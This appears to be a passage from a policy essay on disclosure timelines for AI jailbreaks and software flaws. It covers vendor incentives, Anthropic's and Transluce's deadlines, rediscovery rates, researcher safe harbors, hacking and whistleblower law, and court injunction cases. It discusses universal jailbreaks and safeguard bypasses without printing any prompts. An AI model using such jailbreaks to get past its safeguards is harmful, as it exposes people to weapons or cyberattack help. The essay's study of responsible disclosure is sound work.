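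Vendors mostly meet these deadlines. Ryan Schoen of Project Zero reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one fix missed its deadline that year. These vendors knew that Project Zero would publish on time, so an unknown researcher reporting the same flaw might have waited longer for a fix.

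### How a deadline changes the vendor's choice

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built an economic model of the deadline. A public body such as CERT/CC chooses the day T on which it will publish, and the vendor then chooses the day τ on which it will release a patch. In simplified form, the vendor tries to minimize

C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

C is the cost of producing the patch, which is higher if the vendor has to hurry. L is the harm to users from attacks before the patch arrives. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that harm the vendor bears, for instance through lost customers. Society would want the vendor to minimize C + L, but the vendor counts only λL of the harm, so it tends to patch too late.

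The public body can change L but not λ. Once it publishes the flaw, every attacker knows about it, and each further day without a patch does more damage. An earlier T therefore increases what the vendor loses by delaying.

Suppose a vendor plans to release a patch on day 90 but could release it on day 30 for an extra $500,000. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it cost users $10,000 a day, and the vendor bears a fifth of that loss. Waiting the extra 60 days costs users $600,000 but the vendor only $120,000, so the vendor waits. If CERT/CC will publish on day 30, and losses would then rise to $50,000 a day, the same delay would cost users $3 million and the vendor $600,000. That is more than the $500,000 cost of hurrying, so the vendor releases the patch on day 30. Society spends $500,000 to avoid the $600,000 that users would have lost if the flaw had stayed secret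 until day 90.

But if hurrying costs the vendor $700,000, it still waits, and the deadline raises users' losses from $600,000 to $3 million. A deadline therefore helps if the threat of publication makes the vendor hurry, but can do a lot of damage otherwise.

For jailbreaks, λ is probably small, because someone who uses a jailbroken chatbot to attack a hospital harms people who may never have been the developer's customers. The developer therefore has less reason to hurry, which argues for a firm deadline. But if the developer misses it, publication harms those same people.

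There is some evidence that publication speeds up patches. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, raising the daily chance of a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the median wait from about 69 days to about 28. Open-source vendors were faster than others, and vendors patched severe flaws more quickly.

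These results concern ordinary software flaws from the early 2000s, when a vendor had to write a patch and then persuade millions of people to install it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a classifier for all users at once, so the extra 30 days Project Zero gives users to install a patch have no real counterpart for such a model.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the change on 16 November. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds, mostly with its Claude models, in other people's software:

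| | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Wait for all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait for flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| If the maintainer doesn't reply, contact an outside coordinator after | 30 days | 15 days |
| After a patch, hold back full technical details for | 45 days | 30 days |

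These deadlines are somewhat flexible. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will also agree on a separate schedule for flaws that nobody can repair quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

The company gave two reasons. Fixes should take less time because AI models can now help write them. And if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw doesn't stay secret as long.

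The first reason does not fit well with Anthropic's own figures. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and, as far as the company knew, patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some reports were recent, and 3,225 were sent before any outside firm had checked them, so they may include false alarms. Even so, finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Large companies have the same problem. In May a Microsoft manager told colleagues that Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. In April alone the model had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

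Anthropic has also extended its own deadline. In November, some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still secret, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. To make the new pace manageable for maintainers, it sends a suggested patch where it can and tries to agree with each project on how fast to send reports before sending many.

None of this binds Anthropic when it receives reports about its own products, which a separate policy governs.

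The second reason looks stronger. Two security firms, Calif and Wiz, recently found the same serious flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz found the flaw independently, along with a second one. Wiz made its first discovery on 19 August with the help of several AI tools, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a timeline on the programmer Willison's blog. Finders who use the same model may well look in the same places, which would make rediscovery more common than one would expect from the number of finders.

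The maintainers and their partners spent about two months preparing a fix and warning the organizations that would have to install it. Then the news leaked, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread on social media and helped other people build working attacks. A 30-day deadline would have expired in mid-September, before the preparations ended, though it would also have left less time for a leak. OpenAI, which took part in the response, is now asking maintainers and researchers how long finders should wait before publishing.

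### How long does a secret last?

Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery than before but gives no rate. For illustration, if a flaw has a constant 1% chance of rediscovery each day, the chance that it is still private after n days is 0.99ⁿ, or about 74% after 30 days and 40% after 90.

Measured rates of rediscovery are lower, and they vary widely. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found that nearly 8% of the flaws in a set of Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had been reported independently by at least two people. *Thousands of Nights*, in full *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined about 200 secret flaws for which someone had already built attacks. Outsiders discovered and published about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris,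 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and Android, and put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. For Android, it was 20% within 90 days.

The gap probably reflects which flaws each team could count. RAND's flaws came from a private collection whose owners benefited from flaws that nobody else would notice. Browsers and Android attract many bounty hunters who report the same flaws. Neither method counts an attacker who finds a flaw and tells nobody, so the true rates are higher. All three studies also predate AI models that can search code for flaws.

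Treating each rate as constant gives the share of flaws that would still be private at the end of various waits:

| Rate of rediscovery | After 30 days | After 45 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 20% in 90 days (Android) | 93% | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| 1% a day (assumed) | 74% | 64% | 55% | 40% |

At RAND's rate, very few secrets are lost during a 90-day wait, but at 1% a day, four times the Android rate, most are.

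A shorter deadline still helps only if the fix comes sooner. At the 1% rate, if a vendor would normally deliver a fix on day 90 and nobody publishes before then, someone else knows of the unfixed flaw for 31 days on average. A 30-day deadline cuts that to four days if it gets the vendor to finish by day 30. If the vendor still delivers on day 90, the average rises to 64 days because the finder publishes on day 30. The 30-day deadline therefore reduces the average only if the fix arrives before about day 57, or by day 38 at the Android rate.

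This calculation makes the deadline look better than it is, because it counts one other person knowing about a flaw the same as everybody knowing. It still shows that Anthropic needs both of its reasons, since if others are slow to rediscover flaws, 30 days is too short unless nearly every maintainer can meet it.

Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, meaning how often people independently find the same one. The UK AISI's quick successes against GPT-5.6 Sol don't provide one, because the institute may have found different jailbreaks from everyone else's. That difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can use any of them, but it matters a lot to the finder, who loses credit only if someone else publishes the same jailbreak.

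Waiting is also a risk for the finder. If the chance that someone else finds the weakness is 1% a day, a researcher who waits 60 days has a 45% chance that someone will find it in that time. The second person may not publish, but the researcher can't count on that.

One protection is to prove the date of a finding without revealing its content. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text of the finding. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once the text is public, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it matches. A researcher could post such a hash on the day of a private report to a developer. It would show that Alice had her jailbreak in March even if Bob published the same one in April. She would need to add some random characters to the text before calculating the hash,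 or someone might guess a short prompt and test it against the hash. The hash wouldn't show that the jailbreak worked, and outsiders could trust only the date it appeared in public. Still, it would give a private report something like the protection that Liao's private sale lacked in *Sanho v. Kaijet*.

### Transluce's 60 days

The 60-day wait in Transluce's August 2026 policy applies only to what the policy calls security vulnerabilities. People must widely agree that the weakness is undesirable, attackers must be able to use it to do concrete harm in the near term, and there must be a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. These vulnerabilities include universal jailbreaks and failures of safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness, which the private bounty programs don't clearly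 allow.

The policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example, but one with no feasible fix fails the third condition of the definition. Transluce seems to assume, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave do, that developers can usually fix these jailbreaks.

Most weaknesses that Transluce studies are behavioral flaws, such as deception, hate speech and poor handling of users in a mental health crisis. Transluce considers three things when deciding whether to give the developer advance notice of a flaw: whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the wait, and whether secrecy makes the public safer. For example, if a chatbot encourages users to stop taking their medication, attackers gain little from knowing this, but users and their families gain a lot. Waiting 60 days to tell them could hurt some of them.

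Transluce may deny advance notice to developers that lack a safe harbor or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Developers therefore earn the waiting period by treating finders decently. This comes closer to protecting early disclosers than any of the software deadlines, which apply to all vendors regardless of how they treat researchers. But it protects finders only by putting pressure on developers. If a developer retaliates anyway, it loses its 60 days' notice, but the finder still loses their account.

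The policy also lets Transluce withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as those for making a chemical weapon, and keep some attack prompts secret so that it can later test whether a fix works. Transluce acknowledges that a non-disclosure agreement could stop it from following the policy. A group that signs one in exchange for special access to a model may therefore end up waiting as long as the developer wants.

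The 60-day limit is a judgment, since there is no data on jailbreaks comparable to Schoen's data on software. It looks generous for a model that runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic needed only 18 days to block Amazon's technique in Fable 5, though it had a strong reason to hurry because its whole product was at stake. When a developer never answers, any limit is better than none. Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI in October 2025, and under Transluce's rule could have published everything except the dangerous details that December.

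It also matters that the wait is counted from the date of the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer may avoid recording risks because the record could later help people sue it. If the wait began only when the developer acknowledged the report, such a developer could delay publication indefinitely by not replying.

### Waiting when no fix is coming

In June 2026 the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. In July they said they were withholding a universal jailbreak because they worried that releasing it would lead to more bans on models. The worry was reasonable, since the US government had only just lifted its restrictions on Fable 5.

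Unlike a waiting period, this kind of silence has no date or event that ends it. If the finder hasn't told the developer either, nobody is working on a fix, and the silence protects people only until someone else finds the jailbreak. Outsiders also can't check the claim, so users don't know whether to trust the model less.

How much keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public depends on the model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that the strongest models, including Fable 5, would cost at least 200 times as much to break as the weakest. Keeping a jailbreak of the weakest model secret does little to protect the public, since almost any attacker can afford to find another. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might be worth keeping secret for months, even if the developer can't fix it.

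Ordinary security research also finds flaws that can't be patched. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift published an attack on a hardware flaw in some iPhones that still run Apple's latest software, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026). Apple can't repair the chips in phones it has already sold, so waiting longer would not have led to a patch for those phones. Publication at least lets the owners decide whether to replace them, but the likely victims of an AI jailbreak have no such choice because they may not use the model at all.

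For Transluce, the lack of a fix can be a reason to publish sooner or a reason never to publish the details, depending on who can use the information. If a behavioral flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, waiting achieves nothing, so users may as well know. If the details would mainly help attackers, Transluce may withhold them, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch.

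A finder can also publish part of the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while the full prompts and harmful answers stay confidential. If a weakness has no fix, the public would at least learn that it exists once the set period ends. But a general description could give too much away. OpenAI warned after the PHP episode that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and a skilled reader may need fewer details to work out a jailbreak than most other vulnerabilities, since they can test guesses on the model.

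## Which laws and company promises protect someone who publishes before a fix?

Most of these laws and promises protect the testing but not the publication. Companies that offer a safe harbor usually promise not to sue people for testing their models, provided they report what they find and then keep it confidential for a while. Belgium excuses good-faith hackers from prosecution only if they publish nothing without a government agency's consent. The main exception is the European Union's whistleblower directive, which protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, but only if they learned of the problem through their work. If no rule settles the matter, a developer can ask a court to stop the publication, and courts have reached different results in fairly similar cases.

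### What a company can promise

A developer can sue a researcher or close their account, so a useful safe harbor has to rule out both. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) drafts one promise against lawsuits and another against account closures.

Under the legal promise, the company will not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and waives any terms of use that forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. Under the technical promise, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, lets researchers appeal suspensions, and restores accounts it wrongly suspended.

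The technical promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, is harder to keep because a researcher's prompts look like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that wants to decide for itself which researchers to trust could have an independent body review its suspensions afterwards.

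In return, the researcher has to report promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for a period agreed in advance, "usually 90 days". The period starts with the report and doesn't depend on a fix, so the draft covers publication before a fix once the period has ended. For example, under a 90-day period, a researcher who reports a jailbreak on 1 March is covered if they publish on 31 May, even if the jailbreak still works, but not if they publish on 1 April.

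Barton-Cooper could have relied on this wording only if xAI's published policy had already set a period, because a company that doesn't reply hasn't agreed to one. The researcher must also keep details confidential if releasing them would break the law, even after a deadline has passed.

Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. The draft would let a researcher argue the point in court, which is better than nothing, but a promise not to sue loses much of its value if the researcher has to go to court to prove that it applies. The promise also covers only civil claims, since a company can't control whether a prosecutor brings charges.

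There is only limited evidence that researchers need such promises. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney that were suspended during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In informal conversations, colleagues also told them that uncertainty leads some researchers to delay publication or share results only with close contacts. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who never did the research because of the uncertainty.

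OpenAI responded to an early draft by widening its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

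Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. Six of the brief's writers had also worked on the 2024 review that produced this finding, so the brief doesn't show whether the companies had improved by 2025.

### The 2025 and 2026 versions

A larger group of 34 authors returned to the subject in 2025. Longpre and Appel summarize the group's proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Under these proposals, a developer would take legal action only if it had evidence that the researcher had broken its testing rules, so the researcher would no longer have to prove good faith first.

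Finders would file a standard report with timestamps, instructions for reproducing the flaw, and figures on how often it occurs. They could file anonymously, which might protect their accounts better than a company's promise would if the developer couldn't trace the prompts. The timestamps would also help settle who found a jailbreak first.

The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them on to every company affected. This would help with a jailbreak like Fire and Rokach's, which worked on several companies' models. The center would also decide how long a sensitive flaw stays private and handle developers' requests for more time, so the finder would lose control over the publication date. Someone who published before the center's deadline would probably have broken the rules and lost the protection.

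In January, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced a standard text, based on this idea, that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, exempt the research from some of the company's terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can't promise anything on the model developer's behalf.

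HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the platform's explanation for customers, lists attempts to bypass a model's safeguards as a protected activity. The company can't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw the protection afterwards. The protection should apply from the start of the research, whether or not the researcher accepted any terms when submitting a report. On these points, HackerOne's version resembles what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

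The safe harbor is vaguer about publication. It protects researchers who "ethically disclose" what they find, without saying whether that includes publishing before a fix. A researcher who waited out the 180 days that HackerOne's general standards set for unresponsive companies would have a good argument that the disclosure was ethical, but one who posted the jailbreak on the first day would not.

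Companies must also opt in to the AI version, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default for every new program. Adopters can display a badge, but HackerOne named none in its announcement. Anthropic appears there as a customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the AI safe harbor. Adoption also doesn't change which products a program covers, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its main model.

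Anthropic's security research policy supports the finder's right to publish in principle. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes the policy's terms, in which Anthropic asks "only to coordinate on the timing". But timing is what matters most to someone who wants to publish before a fix, and the same terms leave it largely to Anthropic.

### American prosecutors and hacking law

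Without a promise from the developer, a researcher in the United States has to rely on the general law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows prosecutions and private lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors they "should decline prosecution" of good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety.

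The definition doesn't mention publication or set a waiting period. A researcher who described a jailbreak in general terms after months without a reply from the developer would seem to meet it. Someone who posted a working jailbreak for weapons advice without telling anyone first would find it harder to show that they had tried to avoid harm.

The policy also protects less than researchers may assume. It states that it creates no right "enforceable at law", so a defendant can't use it to have a case thrown out. It doesn't affect lawsuits by developers. It concerns security flaws, which may not include a chatbot encouraging users to stop taking their medication. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The department said in 2024 that it was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws, according to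 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Cohen was still waiting for guidance in January 2026.

### Is a jailbreak a broken lock?

Another American law that worries researchers is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Since software is a copyrighted work, a developer might argue that a jailbreak circumvents one of these locks. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, and in the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for one to cover testing AI systems for bias, harmful output and similar problems.

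The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption on advice set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), but the reasoning was more favorable to researchers than the result. The Office found that a model's safeguards are not really locks, because a nearly infinite variety of ordinary prompts gets past them. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other prompt and doesn't disable anything. A developer who objects to one is objecting to a breach of its terms of service. The Office also found that neither opening a new account after a ban nor getting around a limit on the number of requests is circumvention.

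The Office also wanted proof that Section 1201 had stopped someone from doing research, and found none. One piece of evidence concerned Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney had banned after Southen reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Southen opened two more accounts and completed the project, though Midjourney banned those too. The Office saw no sign that Midjourney had relied on Section 1201. The paper from Longpre and colleagues had cited a petition for an exemption as a sign of the problem, but the Office replied that a petition can't be evidence for itself.

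This criticism of the evidence is fair, but it also confirms that account bans are a separate problem. Southen lost three accounts and the fees paid for them, and a copyright exemption could not have restored either.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the U.S. Copyright Office in these proceedings, thought, unlike the Office, that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. It therefore supported an exemption, and it gave more weight than the Office did to researchers' statements that the law had deterred them. The Office was unpersuaded and worried that an unnecessary exemption would imply that everything outside it was illegal.

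The refusal may have helped people who publish early more than an exemption would have. These exemptions can lift only the ban on circumvention, not Section 1201's separate ban on supplying other people with tools for it. An exemption would therefore have covered the testing but not publishing a program that automates it. If a jailbreak prompt doesn't circumvent anything, publishing it shouldn't count as supplying such a tool either.

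A court could still disagree, since the Office was only deciding whether to recommend an exemption. Suzy Wilson, an Office official, told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose allies had asked for the clarification, called it a partial win because researchers could still be sued over other techniques or under other laws.

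U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that in October 2026 the Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue until 2030. But it applies to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or has the owner's permission to test, so it suits someone testing an open-weight model on their own computer better than someone testing a model on the developer's servers.

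### State laws on AI

State legislatures have considered many AI bills but have not filled this gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, which disclose.io published in August 2026, reviewed ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of them makes researchers liable for anything or contains a safe harbor for research. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no provision for research either.

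The review was mainly about people who use AI models to test other systems, but its argument also applies to people who test the models. The laws require developers to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks but don't require them to accommodate research. This gives developers another reason to block a suspicious account rather than investigate who is behind it. The review presents this as an inference, since no state orders developers to block such accounts.

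Connecticut comes closest to a remedy. Its law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes tests that the system's owner has approved. This doesn't help someone who jailbreaks a model without the developer's approval. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Someone whom the developer has ignored could try this if the weakness has led to such an incident, but the law doesn't say that they may publish if the state ignores the report too.

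### Belgium, Portugal, Britain and China

Some other countries have written rules for hackers into their statutes:

| Country | Does the law protect good-faith testing? | May the finder publish before a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Yes, if the finder reports quickly | Only if the national cybersecurity agency agrees |
| Portugal | Yes, if the finder reports at once and doesn't do it for profit | The exemption doesn't cover it |
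| United Kingdom | Not as of December 2025, when the government said it was working on a defense | No specific protection |
| China | No general exemption | No, unless the authorities have assessed the case first |

Belgium has excused good-faith hackers from several criminal offenses since February 2023, and its current rules date from 2024. The hacker must not intend harm and must do no more than necessary to confirm the flaw. The hacker must also notify both the system's owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and send them a full report within 72 hours of the discovery. The hacker may not publish anything about the flaw without the Centre's agreement.

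For an early discloser, this is both better and worse than a company safe harbor. The developer can't block publication forever by refusing to answer, because the Centre decides. But there is no deadline after which the finder may publish without its approval. If the Centre refused and the finder published anyway, the finder would lose protection for the testing as well, even though it was already over.

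Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must immediately report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, and they may not use methods such as phishing or malware. They must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix. They also may not seek any economic advantage beyond normal pay for their work, which could be a problem for someone hoping for a bounty.

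Both laws excuse hackers from punishment for breaking into computer systems. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account may not have broken into anything, so they might not need this protection, and it would not stop the developer from closing their account. A Belgian or Portuguese exemption also would not bind a court in California, where several of the large developers have their headquarters.

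Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime, with no exception for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defense for researchers who find and share flaws, if they meet certain safeguards.

A defense that covered only access would still leave people who publish at risk of prosecution. The same act makes it an offense to supply an "article", which includes electronic data, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code could conceivably be such an article. A prosecutor would have to prove that the finder held this belief, and if the finder had warned the developer in writing that attackers would use the jailbreak, the warning would be some of the proof.

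China has the strictest rule. Since September 2021, its regulations have forbidden anyone to publish a flaw in a network product before the maker offers a fix. Anyone who thinks the public needs to know sooner must consult the maker and report to two ministries, which assess the case before publication. People who find flaws also can't share them before publication with foreign organizations other than the maker, and the maker must report flaws to the government within two days. The regulations were written for ordinary hardware and software, and it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks. If they do, a Chinese researcher who found a jailbreak affecting several foreign models could warn each developer but not, say, the UK AI Security Institute.

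A patent-style grace period couldn't work under the Chinese rule, because it would reward something the law forbids. In Belgium, it could work only after the Centre had agreed to the publication, when the finder would need it less.

### The European right to go public

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive provides two main routes to protection for people who publicly disclose a breach of EU law. It doesn't require the breach to have ended first.

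The first applies when someone has reported the breach to the competent authority, either directly or after reporting it inside the organization, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to act, or six in justified cases. An organization that receives an internal report also has three months, starting seven days after the report was made if the organization never acknowledges it.

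Suppose a contractor who tests a model for a European developer finds a serious weakness and reports it to both the developer and the regulator on 1 March. If neither acts, the contractor can go public in June, or in September if the regulator has good reason to take longer. Reporting only to the developer would not be enough, however long it ignored the report.

The second route lets people go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. They can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, perhaps because the authority is itself involved.

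The protection is stronger than anything in the company promises. Employers may not dismiss or otherwise punish the whistleblower, and they must prove they had another reason for any action that looks like punishment. No contract can waive these rights, including a non-disclosure agreement. The whistleblower is also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

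But the directive protects only people who learned of the breach through their work and could face work-related retaliation for reporting it. That includes employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, former staff and job applicants. According to the preamble, they need protection because, unlike bystanders, they depend economically on the organization they report. An independent researcher who jailbreaks a model at home is a bystander in this sense. A researcher whose employer has no connection with the developer, as in Barton-Cooper's case, probably is too.

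Someone in a private bounty program is harder to classify. They have signed a contract, may be paid, and can lose access for breaking the rules, which looks a little like freelance work. A court might accept that comparison, but it would be risky to publish on that assumption.

The weakness must also involve a breach of the law, and a jailbreak alone doesn't make a model illegal. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that knew of a universal jailbreak for weapons advice might be in breach if it did nothing, but probably not if it was working on a fix.

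The danger route is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because publishing the method may create the danger that justifies going public. The directive offers a way to avoid this problem, because it releases whistleblowers from their duty of secrecy only if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. Saying what the model will do and how long the developer has known is enough to reveal that the developer has ignored a dangerous weakness. The prompts would seldom be necessary, except perhaps to convince people who doubt that the weakness exists.

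### Three attempts to stop a publication

Most researchers who are not whistleblowers have no statute that settles whether they may publish. A developer that learns of a planned talk or article could ask a judge to forbid it. Judges faced this question over ordinary security flaws in three well-known cases:

| Case | What the researchers planned to publish | Did a fix exist? | What the court ordered |
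|---|---|---|---|
| NXP v. Radboud University (Netherlands, 2008) | An article on breaking the chip in many transit and access cards | No, short of replacing or upgrading the systems | Publication could go ahead |
| MBTA v. Anderson (United States, 2008) | A conference talk on weaknesses in Boston's transit tickets and cards | No, the transit authority wanted five months | A ten-day ban, which a second judge refused to extend |
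| Volkswagen v. Garcia (England, 2013) | An article that included the secret algorithm in a chip that prevents car theft | No, not for cars already on the road | No publication of the algorithm until a full trial |

In the first case, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen had worked out how the MIFARE Classic chip encrypted its data. They told the Dutch government and NXP, the manufacturer, in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them, arguing that the article would infringe its copyright in the algorithm and help criminals. The court refused in July, citing freedom of expression and the public's interest in knowing about the flaw. It also found that any damage to NXP would come from selling a defective chip, not from the article.

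Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, sued three MIT students a few weeks later. They were due to speak at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas on 10 August, and had met the authority only a few days earlier. They said they would leave out the details someone would need to ride for free. On 9 August a federal judge ordered them not to share anything that would materially help others attack the ticketing system. On 19 August another judge let the order lapse. The MBTA had relied on a part of the CFAA that forbids sending harmful code to a computer, and the judge thought that giving a talk probably didn't count as sending code.

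The students won only after the conference had ended. Even a weak legal claim can therefore stop a talk if it is made shortly beforehand, much as HID's patent letter had stopped IOActive's talk the year before. The order also did little for the MBTA, because the conference had already handed out the slides and the MBTA's own court filing made public the students' confidential report explaining the flaws.

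Volkswagen had more success in London, where the High Court granted it a temporary injunction in June 2013. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud had studied a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. The court ruled against them even though they had told the chip's maker about nine months before they planned to publish, far more than the usual 90 days. The judge acknowledged the importance of academic freedom but gave more weight to the risk of car theft and to how the researchers had obtained the chip's algorithm. They had extracted it from software sold on the internet, whose makers had probably acquired it improperly. Volkswagen was willing to accept an article without the algorithm, but the researchers refused to leave it out.

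The Dutch and English cases both concerned academic work on a chip that nobody could repair remotely, and in both the researchers had given months of notice. The most likely reason for the different results is where the information came from. The Radboud team had analyzed a chip that anyone could buy, while Garcia's team had relied on what looked like a stolen secret. The courts also applied different national laws, and a Dutch judge might have viewed car theft differently.

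A researcher who finds a jailbreak by trying prompts on a public model is more like the Radboud team, because the method is the researcher's own work, although the testing may have broken the developer's terms. Someone who builds a jailbreak from a leaked internal document, or from information learned under a non-disclosure agreement, is closer to Garcia's position, and the developer would have a simple claim for breach of confidence or contract.

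None of these judges had to consider harm on the scale that a jailbreak for chemical weapons might cause. An American case suggests that the scale would matter. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though American courts rarely ban publication in advance and the author had used public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and the article appeared that November.

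Garcia and his colleagues reached an agreement with the car industry and published their article in August 2015, two years late and with one sentence removed.

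## What would a grace period for AI weaknesses contain, and would it work?

A patent grace period protects people who publish before they file. A rule for jailbreaks would probably work better if it protected people who report privately before they publish. Finders would lose little by waiting if they still counted as first, and the developer would have time to work on a fix before attackers could read about the jailbreak. For a flaw that attackers can't use, such as bad medical advice, the finder could safely publish first, as in patent law.

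Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule as a whole, so the draft below combines patent law with published proposals for handling AI weaknesses. Developers would have to agree to the protection against bans, lawsuits and lost bounties unless a legislature imposed the rule, but other parts, such as a public record of who reported what and when, would not need their consent.

### Protecting publication or the private report

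Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak and can either publish it now or report it privately and wait. Publishing now brings credit worth C. There is a chance p that the developer punishes the researcher, for instance by closing an account or suing, at a cost of L. Reporting and waiting earns a bounty B, but there is a chance q that someone else publishes first and takes all the credit. On average, the two choices pay:

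Publish now: C − pL

Report and wait: (1 − q)C + B

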